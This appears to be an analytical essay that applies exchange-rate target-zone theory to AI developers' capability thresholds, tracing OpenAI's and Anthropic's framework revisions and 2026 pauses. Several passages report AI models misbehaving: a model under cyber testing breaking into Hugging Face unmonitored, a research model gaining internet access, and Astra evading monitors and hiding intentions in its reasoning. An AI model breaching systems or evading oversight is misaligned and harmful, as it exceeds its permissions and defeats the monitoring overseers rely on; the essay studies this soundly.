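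The calming effect then reverses across the whole band. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 10, a 1 percent rise in the fundamental moves the dollar by about 1.7 percent at the centre and 2 percent at the edge. This can't happen in Krugman's model of doubt, where the worst outcome is a free float, because a bank that abandons its band there leaves the fundamental unchanged. In a realignment, the bank pushes the fundamental up, for example by creating money, and traders buy dollars in advance.

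The turning point is one half only because the two possible moves are the same size. In general, traders multiply the size of each move by its probability and compare the results. If a realignment moved the fundamental more than four times as far as a defence, a 20 percent chance of realignment would be enough to reverse the calming effect. The same could happen near an AI threshold if people expected the developer to redefine the threshold and then move ahead quickly.

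A bank with a one-in-ten chance of realigning each time its band is tested has less than an even chance of holding the band through seven tests. Bertola and Caballero point out that such a bank can't use the small interventions of Krugman's model. A random walk held exactly at an edge touches it again and again within any short interval, so even a tiny chance of realignment at each touch would cause one immediately. To defend the band, the bank instead has to push the fundamental well away from the edge.

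Moving the band doesn't save the bank's reserves in the long run either. Martínez-García (2015), in *On the Sustainability of Exchange Rate Target Zones with Central Parity Realignments*, considered a similar model in which the fundamental has no trend. At each edge the bank is equally likely to gain or lose reserves, whatever the probability of realignment, so its reserves follow a random walk and eventually run out. Corbae, Neely and Weller (1995), in *Endogenous Realignments and the Sustainability of a Target Zone*, found an even tighter limit in their own model, where no intervention policy could support the band once expectations of realignment reached quite moderate levels.

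### What happened in European bands

The European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which began in 1979, gave economists many currency bands to test the theory on. Bertola and Caballero used weekly prices of the German mark in French francs from April 1979 to December 1987, when the band extended 2.25 percent either side of the centre. If traders had fully trusted the band, the mark should have spent most of its time near the edges and been least volatile there. French interest rates should also have fallen relative to German ones as the mark neared the top, because traders would have expected it to fall again.

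The data contradicted the model on all three points. The mark was usually well inside the band, it became more volatile near the upper edge, and interest rates there implied a further fall in the franc. Bertola and Caballero excluded the jumps at realignments from their volatility measure, so those jumps don't explain the extra volatility. But governments had moved the band six times in less than nine years, so traders had good reason to expect another move.

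With p set at 0.9 for the upper edge, the realignment model reproduced the main features of the data. This is limited support for the model, because Bertola and Caballero chose the parameters to match the broad pattern and did not estimate them statistically. They also thought the system had become more credible after 1987, and they cited Swedish evidence that did not fit their account, since interest rates there tended to predict a return towards the centre.

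Duarte, Andrade and Duarte (2010), in *Exchange Rate Target Zones*, reviewed two decades of such tests and found that most had rejected Krugman's model. Exchange rates clustered in the middle of their bands, and several studies failed to find lower volatility near the edges. According to the review, Flood, Rose and Mathieson found few signs of the S-shaped curve in the mechanism's currencies from 1979 to 1990, and the curve was no clearer where the band was more credible, as with the Dutch guilder.

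Researchers looking for the curve usually calculated the fundamental from the exchange rate and the difference in interest rates, which requires a value for γ. Flood, Rose and Mathieson's estimates of γ were mostly small and often negative, so they also assumed values of 0.1 and 1. The honeymoon effect looked weak at 0.1 and somewhat stronger at 1.

Any effect may have been small. For the French and Spanish currencies after 1993, Bartolini and Prati used a volatility of 4 percent a year and a γ of 0.5. With those numbers, the fundamental could go about 2 percent past a fully credible edge before the bank had to act. With a γ of 0.1, that distance would be 0.9 percent, and doubts about the bank would shrink it further.

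The clustering in the middle has another likely cause, which is that central banks did not wait for the edges. They often intervened inside the band to push the rate back towards the centre. If traders expect such a policy to pull the fundamental back at a yearly rate κ, the exchange rate responds to the fundamental with a slope of

1/(1 + γκ)

even if there is no band. With γ = 2 and κ = 0.5, the slope is one half everywhere. Expected intervention still calms the rate, but it does so across the whole range, and adding limits makes little further difference. Duarte and colleagues concluded that real bands work much like a managed float, in which the bank steers the rate without fixed limits.

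The European record is evidence against a strong honeymoon effect concentrated near the edges, but it does not show that traders ignored expected policy. When the mark became more volatile near the top of its French band, traders were probably anticipating a realignment. The review reports that Rose and Svensson found a slope of less than one after adjusting their estimates for expected realignments, although the curve still did not flatten at the edges.

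A few other studies found part of the predicted pattern. The European system required each member to defend its currency against all the others, not only the mark. When Honohan measured the distance to the nearest of these limits, the Belgian franc did spend most of its time near an edge. Taylor and Iannizzotto detected the curve for the French franc, but only close to the edges, and thought the honeymoon effect might be too small to matter in practice. *An EMS target zone model in discrete time* (1998) allowed for the sudden large moves and bursts of volatility that are common in currency markets. It still found an S-shape, though a less pronounced one, and the European currencies fell into two distinct groups by how curved the relation was.

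### The Swiss franc floor

The best support for Krugman's model comes from Switzerland. During the euro crisis, investors bought Swiss francs for safety, and the price of a euro fell from above 1.67 francs in October 2007 to 1.007 in August 2011. This hurt Swiss exporters. On September 6, 2011, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency if necessary. The euro then mostly stayed between 1.20 and 1.24 francs for more than three years.

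Lera and Sornette sorted their ten-second prices from this period into 100 bins by level. Within each bin, they estimated drift from the average change to the next price and volatility from the typical size of that change. They compared both with the model, in which drift near an edge is a constant, α, and volatility is β times the square root of the distance to the edge.

Both α and β depend on σ and γ, which nobody knows. But σ and γ cancel out of the ratio √α/β, which must equal 0.5 if the model is right. The fitted value was 0.68 ± 0.22, so the prediction lies within one standard error. Lera and Sornette also tried letting volatility depend on powers of the distance other than the square root, but this did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.74). In data from 2005 to 2007 and from 2008 to 2010, before the floor existed, volatility was roughly the same at all levels.

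The volatility result is more persuasive than the ratio. Volatility clearly fell towards the floor, and nothing similar appeared in the earlier periods, although the high p-value means only that the data gave no reason to prefer another power. The ratio depends on the imprecise estimate of the drift, and its own error is wide enough to fit quite different theories. In the same paper, Lera and Sornette compare the euro to a particle moving through a fluid near a wall, a model that predicts a ratio of about 0.71, closer to the fitted value than Krugman's 0.5.

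In their view, the model needs both rigorous defence of the limit and sustained pressure on it. They contrast the Swiss case with Hong Kong, where pressure on the currency was less consistent and the rate sometimes moved slightly past its limit.

### How the floor ended

The Swiss National Bank could create francs without limit, so unlike a bank supporting a weak currency, it could not run out of what it was selling. Its difficulty was that the foreign currency it bought would lose value if the franc later rose. Chen and colleagues report that these reserves grew from 254 billion francs at the end of 2011 to 495 billion at the end of 2014, or from almost 45 percent of Swiss GDP to almost 80 percent.

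*Foreign exchange interventions under a one-sided target zone regime* (Hertrich, 2020) reports that criticism of this risk grew while the floor was in place. In November 2014 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to make the Swiss National Bank hold at least 20 percent of its reserves in gold. The European Central Bank was about to begin large bond purchases, which would put more pressure on the euro. Fritz Zurbrügg, a member of the Swiss bank's governing board, later said that holding the floor would have taken around 100 billion francs in January 2015 alone. That is about fifteen times the average monthly growth in reserves over the previous three years.

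On January 15, 2015, the bank dropped the floor without warning. Within minutes the franc rose 40 percent against the euro, then soon lost part of that gain. The bank said that the floor had been an exceptional and temporary measure, that the franc was less overvalued than before, and that the economy had had time to adjust. It also cut its interest rate to −0.75 percent to make the franc less attractive.

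The calm before that day was good evidence of what traders believed. In Krugman's model of a doubted promise, even 99 percent credibility leaves about a seventh of the usual volatility at the limit. Lera and Sornette's estimates fit a curve on which volatility falls to zero there, as it should if traders were almost certain the bank would keep its promise. However, Lera and Sornette pooled the whole period and assumed that the pattern did not change over time, so any doubts that appeared in the last few weeks would hardly have shown up in their results.

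The calm was much weaker evidence about whether the bank would keep its promise. Traders had watched it defend the floor for three years, but they could not infer from this how large a loss it would accept when the cost rose. The exchange rate also hid how much pressure was building, as it does near any trusted limit. The euro could stay just above 1.20 francs while the bank's reserves nearly doubled, so the growing cost of the defence was visible in the bank's accounts rather than in the price.

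## Whether AI developers' thresholds are credible commitments

The Swiss National Bank made a simple promise that a euro would not cost less than 1.20 francs. AI developers' promises are harder to state because the response to a crossed threshold depends on the developer, the ability and the current version of the policy. Damping requires people to expect a costly response, so it matters what developers have promised, who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and what developers did when a model came close.

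### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to promising to stop development. The April 2025 version sets two levels for each kind of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In AI research, a model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is lower,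 requiring a doubling of the pace of progress rather than a fivefold increase.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

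*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. The promised halt would therefore last until OpenAI finished writing its own Critical standard, and it might be very short if OpenAI wrote the standard quickly.

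Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, attaches a longer list of measures to its AI research threshold. The company plans ambitious research on security, complete records of its important AI development work, systematic checks of how its models behave, and tougher internal attacks on its own safeguards. It also plans to publish Risk Reports on all this and have an outside expert review them. It promises to delay development in only two situations:

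- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, have to approve the decision only if Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

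The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company plans to secure it against theft and write an argument that releasing it would be safe, which needs approval from an internal governance body. The company too warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

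The law makes developers' safety frameworks more binding but lets developers decide most of what the frameworks contain. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, they define risk tiers and decide which they would accept. If a model's risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it before they offer the model in Europe.

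OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. But the voluntary Preparedness Framework makes the stronger promise, because it calls for a halt to development, whereas under the newer document OpenAI only withholds deployment until further measures reduce the risk.

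These laws also penalise a developer more for breaking its framework than for changing it. Under California's law, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. A company approaching a threshold it no longer wants to honour can therefore revise the threshold openly and legally. Its position is much like that of a central bank that would rather realign its currency band than break a promise to defend it.

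### How Anthropic's pause commitment became conditional

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and these revisions are the best public record of how a developer treats a commitment over time. The table is based on the changelog Anthropic publishes with the policy. The last column is a judgement about how each revision affected the commitment.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
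|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds an AI research threshold. An ability to survive and copy itself now leads to more tests instead of automatic safeguards. Drops a fixed safety margin below thresholds | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
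| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause commitment and adds regular Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Higher bar |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
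| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the acceleration threshold | Higher bar |

Some of these changes came after Anthropic had trouble following its own rules. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that under version 1.0 it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between full assessments from three to six months to avoid rushing elicitation.

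The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because it narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. The change came in May 2025, and later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, for the first time. Among insiders, the old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to guard against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that they would more likely get around the safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway.

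Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question for biology, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. A company acting alone also might not be able to meet the highest security levels. A RAND report had called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

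Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had also considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

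One argument against the change is that competition was already obvious in 2023. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would set the developer back, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment as it got closer to the capability levels where that would happen. The two remaining promises to delay also don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which competitors are close behind and their safety measures are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic has said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies.

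On the other hand, a promise that few people believe does little, like a central bank's promise to defend its currency when traders doubt it will. If informed people already thought in 2025 that Anthropic would not stop alone while others continued, they lost little when it said so. Anthropic may even have gained credibility for the smaller promises it kept. But the old policy also put pressure on Anthropic's own staff, which the company says led them to build the filters against weapons questions that became part of ASL-3. Version 3.0 is meant to keep that pressure through a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

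### A threshold that kept moving

The AI research threshold changed more than any other, and it changed while models were approaching it. Under the 2025 policy, the lower of its two levels covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached that level, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The company added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

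Two weeks later, version 3.0 no longer had a threshold for entry-level research. This looks like realignment, although Anthropic kept the main response that the threshold was supposed to trigger, a report on sabotage risk. It had already promised to write one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 then made Risk Reports regular.

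In version 3.0, Anthropic set the new threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress, which is the higher bar.

By version 3.4, Anthropic counted a dramatic acceleration only if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compared progress with two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research also had to plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration had to seem likely if the trend continued. Anthropic did not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate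 of progress constant. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

These conditions mostly make the threshold harder to reach, but "or expect" makes it easier, because a forecast is enough. The revision of the threshold for new biological weapons also made it harder to reach in one way and easier in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The later text requires a model that can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, a more demanding ability, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. A company that wanted only to avoid its thresholds would probably not have made the changes that make them easier to reach.

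### OpenAI at the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI was the first to report a model that might have reached the top level of its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests that were only a few days old. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its actions as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued.

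On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

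In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

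OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Only a small group of testers would at first have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate security work. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it first announced its doubts.

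Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It acted within a day, without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. It delayed work, gave up some sales of advanced cyber tools and took on continuing monitoring costs. But it did not stop all development of Astra, even though its framework called for a halt until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the new security requirements were that specification, and that work resumed only once it met them. The framework allows this reading because the halt was to last only until OpenAI had written a standard. It set no minimum length for the halt and did not require an outsider to approve the standard.

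That discretion mattered because the evidence about the safeguards was mixed. In the *Safety overview* (2026) for the release, OpenAI reported that Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor but was less likely to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI was relying on. The framework did not require a reviewer with no interest in the launch, though such a reviewer might have reached the same decision.

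OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, but it released a Critical model while it was still rewriting the document. It said it would move towards more control, requiring monitoring, security and evidence of good behaviour throughout training as well as at release. A realignment can therefore tighten a policy, though people planning around the old threshold would still have been unsure what rule would apply a few months later.

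### Anthropic's declaration in November

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus, and it declared there that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had previously failed to recognise one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace rather than on what it had observed from current models.

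The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected pace. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold as early as July. However, the November decision depended on forecasts, and Anthropic did not publish which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

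In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic had already planned most of the measures listed beside the threshold, such as better records and security research.

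The policy is also unclear about what should happen when a threshold is met by expectation rather than by an existing model. Anthropic's promises of delay and its strictest requirement for outside review both apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. If the company's rate of progress has crossed that threshold but no existing model has, a reader could argue that these provisions do not yet apply. But the first promise of delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which may describe the models it was forecasting. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would be hard to show two months after the release of Astra.

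The declaration was candid but had little immediate effect. Anthropic reported the crossing before its data had confirmed it, which is the case the words "or expect" were meant to cover, and did so in a document where misleading investors can bring legal penalties. But the threshold would have given anyone at Anthropic who foresaw this outcome in the summer little reason to slow down.

### Pauses that thresholds did not cause

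OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, mostly for reasons other than defending a threshold. A few weeks before the Astra announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model, which was being tested for its hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

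| What OpenAI stopped | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in research clusters where frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Mainly the incident |
| Astra work below the new security requirements | From August 7 | Capability threshold |
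| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Security and evidence of alignment, after both events |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28 | Failed alignment tests |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. On August 18, OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it described the pause as following the breach. OpenAI gave no start or end dates in either account, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed.

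The last two cases are clearer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), it said it had since moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Those tests assess how a model behaves, not the capabilities that a capability threshold covers.

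Nobody could have predicted the level of capability at which these incidents would occur, so they can't explain a slowdown just below an announced threshold. They are still relevant to credibility, because they show that OpenAI will delay its own work when it sees an immediate danger. In September it stopped all training of its most capable models for eleven days. But on August 7, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. That decision is probably a better guide to how OpenAI would respond to the next threshold than the longer pauses around it.

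### Which kind of edge these thresholds resemble

None of these thresholds works like the hard edge in Krugman's basic model. People cannot tell exactly where the thresholds are, and an AI model that reaches one does not have to stop there. A central bank that defends a ceiling cancels any further rise, whereas OpenAI let Astra cross once it had added safeguards, and Anthropic announced its crossing while still assessing what it implied. Developers can therefore cross a threshold by meeting its requirements, and the most that people should expect to lose by crossing is the time and effort this takes.

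The soft edge describes safeguards well, and the commitments to them look fairly credible. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 without being sure that its model required it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same practice of treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule this out. Both companies accepted real burdens. However, Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable and warned that this might not be true of higher levels, so its record on ASL-3 is weak evidence about more demanding promises.

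The target-zone model fits commitments to pause better when it assumes that people expect the band to move (a realignment). Anthropic introduced its AI research threshold in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026, or about once every five months. Governments moved the band between the French franc and the German mark about once every year and a half in its first nine years, and traders came to expect it. The comparison is rough, because some of Anthropic's changes were clarifications and not all of them raised the threshold. But Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally before any model had required it to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the commitment.

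In Bertola and Caballero's model, expected realignment can even reverse the calming effect of a band. For a similar reversal near an AI threshold, a developer would have to do something like hold back a large training run until it had rewritten the rule, then speed up. OpenAI did restart its largest run on August 28, but only after putting new security requirements in place, and its announcements don't suggest that it then tried to make up for lost time. Weak damping explains the evidence better than this kind of reversal does.

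Only two crossings of such high thresholds are publicly known, both in the second half of 2026, so any estimate of credibility is uncertain. Based on those two cases, a manager whose next model was approaching a top-level threshold could reasonably have planned for several weeks of partial delay, high monitoring costs, limits on some customers and more public reporting. A long halt that competitors did not share would have seemed unlikely.

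## How an expected threshold could change a developer's choices

A developer may accept several weeks of partial delay, extra monitoring and some lost sales in exchange for a much better model. Whether expecting these consequences changes anything beforehand depends on who anticipates them and what they can still change. In Krugman's model, traders look ahead, and their trades move the exchange rate. To apply his result to AI, we have to choose what corresponds to the exchange rate and what corresponds to the fundamental, and the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

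### Which AI quantity behaves like an exchange rate

Krugman's target-zone theory doesn't apply well under the most direct comparison, which treats a model's real ability as the exchange rate and the computing, data and research behind it as the fundamental. An exchange rate is a price, so it moves as soon as traders change their minds, but expecting a pause doesn't make a trained model less able. Ability comes from months of work, and expectations can affect only the work a developer has yet to do.

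Arbitrage flattens the exchange rate at the edge of a credible band, an effect called smooth pasting. Ability has no counterpart to this, because nobody can sell ability to profit from a stop they expect at the threshold. Ability could therefore keep rising at full speed until a model crosses it.

The two cases also differ in who makes the decisions. In a currency target zone, traders bet on the central bank's promise to defend the band, but no trader can move its edge. An AI developer builds the model, writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, so its expectations about the threshold are largely expectations about its own later decisions.

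A closer match for the exchange rate is the price that investors put on the developer, with real ability as the fundamental. Suppose ability grows by 12 units a year, each unit adds 10 to the company's value, and crossing the threshold will cost 20, once. If investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, the expected cost lowers the company's value today by

20 e^(−0.1t)

where t is the number of years until the crossing. This has the same exponential form as the discount in Krugman's model, but it hardly changes near the threshold. It is already 18.1 a year before the crossing, and it rises to 20. Over that year the growth in ability adds 120 to the company's value and the approaching cost takes away about 2, so the value grows less than 2 percent more slowly than it otherwise would. Krugman's discount is much steeper because a central bank's ceiling cancels all further growth, whereas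 this developer pays a toll and carries on.

Even if a developer's value leveled off, its models could keep improving, just as the fundamental keeps moving in the currency model. Their progress would slow only if the lower valuation left the developer with less money for computing.

Published test results could also play the role of the exchange rate in Krugman's model, because developers choose them with the future in mind and can change them quickly. If results levelled off below a threshold while real ability kept rising, they would look much like an exchange rate near the edge of a credible target zone. But the shape of the curve would be unpredictable, because no arbitrage ties the results to real ability. The main restraint on developers is the chance that outside testers, customers or competitors discover the gap between results and ability.

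That leaves the developer's plans for how much to spend on the next training run and which abilities to train. These plans depend on expectations and affect real ability later, so changing them is the most direct way for an expected threshold to slow AI progress. But in making them, one company compares costs and benefits, and the currency equations add little to that. A model from the economics of taxes and regulation fits better.

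### A cost that jumps at the threshold

A notch is a cost that jumps at a cutoff. American banks face one at $10 billion in assets, where a federal cap on their debit-card fees begins to apply. People who can control which side they land on tend to choose the cheaper one, and the resulting pile-up of cases is called bunching.

Suppose each unit of a model's ability is worth b to its developer, and crossing a threshold T costs the developer K. Let T be 100, b be 10 and K be 20. A model just below the threshold is worth almost 1,000. A model at 101 is worth 1,010 minus 20, or 990, so the developer would have done better to stop just below the threshold. The developer breaks even at T + K/b, which is 102.

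| Ability within the developer's reach | Worth of a model at that level | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 980 | Go to 98 |
| 101 | 990 | Stop just below 100 |
| 102 | 1,000 | Either |
| 103 | 1,010 | Cross |
| 110 | 1,080 | Cross |

The threshold affects only developers that would otherwise land between 100 and 102. A developer that can reach only 98, or one that can reach 110, has no reason to hold back. In Krugman's model, by contrast, the exchange rate flattens gradually over a wide range. If AI thresholds work like notches, we should expect normal growth up to the threshold, some models just below it, and few just above.

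The example leaves out the cost of making a model more capable. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) shows that, for taxpayers, the cost of effort widens the range of people who stop at a cutoff. The last units of capability before a developer's ideal stopping point are barely worth their cost, so the developer loses little by giving them up. If each further unit costs *a* more than the last, and crossing the threshold costs *K*, the developer stops at the threshold whenever its ideal level is less than √(2*K*/*a*) above it. With *a* = 1, that distance is 6.3 units instead of 2. A developer whose ideal is 104 loses only 8 by stopping at 100, less than the 20 it would pay to cross.

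### Delay and preparation

A taxpayer settles on an income each year, but an AI developer expects to keep improving, so stopping below a threshold usually means crossing it later. Suppose the capability a developer can reach rises by one unit a month, and each unit earns 10 a month. Crossing the threshold has a one-time cost of 20, which the developer will eventually have to pay. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, delaying that payment saves only 0.2 a month, so it is worth waiting less than a day.

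A continuing burden of 20 a month, such as monitoring, gives a stronger reason to wait. If the developer can improve its next model privately while selling one just under 100, it should wait two months and then release a model at 102. Outsiders would see a plateau followed by a jump.

Waiting is harder when the threshold also covers models that the developer has not released. The developer then has to pass through 101 to reach 102, and bear the burden on the way. Compared with staying at 100, it loses 20 over the first two months and earns that back over the next two. So it would stop at 100 only if it expected progress to end within about four months, or cared little about what happened after that.

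The prospect of a long halt could affect a developer's choices much earlier. A data centre that takes two years to build is worth less if its owner expects to stop training before it opens. A developer that expected such a halt might cut its investment years before reaching the threshold, and its models would improve more slowly. This is probably the closest that real ability could come to Krugman's damping. But developers would have to expect long halts, and there is little reason to in the record of 2026.

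Developers can also prepare safeguards in advance. If a developer has already spent 15 of the 20, it can't recover that money by stopping, so only the remaining 5 counts and the gap shrinks to half a unit. The threshold has then changed the developer's behaviour without slowing its approach, except where staff who build safeguards would otherwise have improved the model. Anthropic had already planned most of the measures attached to its AI research threshold, so crossing it would trigger few new ones.

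### Rivals and shared rules

Suppose two developers can both reach 101. Each has a model worth 1,000 if both stop and 990 if both cross. If only one crosses, it takes customers worth 15 from the other, so it gets 1,005 and the one that stopped gets 985. Crossing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both cross and end up with 990. If the customers are worth only 5, stopping is better whatever the other does.

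Expectations matter most when falling behind hurts a developer more than leading helps it. If a developer loses 15 by stopping alone but gains only 5 by crossing the threshold alone, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay, which both depend on what competitors have or do, make sense in this situation. A rule that bound both developers would make it much easier to stop.

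*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a different pair of companies, one that makes a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The general-purpose developer then invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue.

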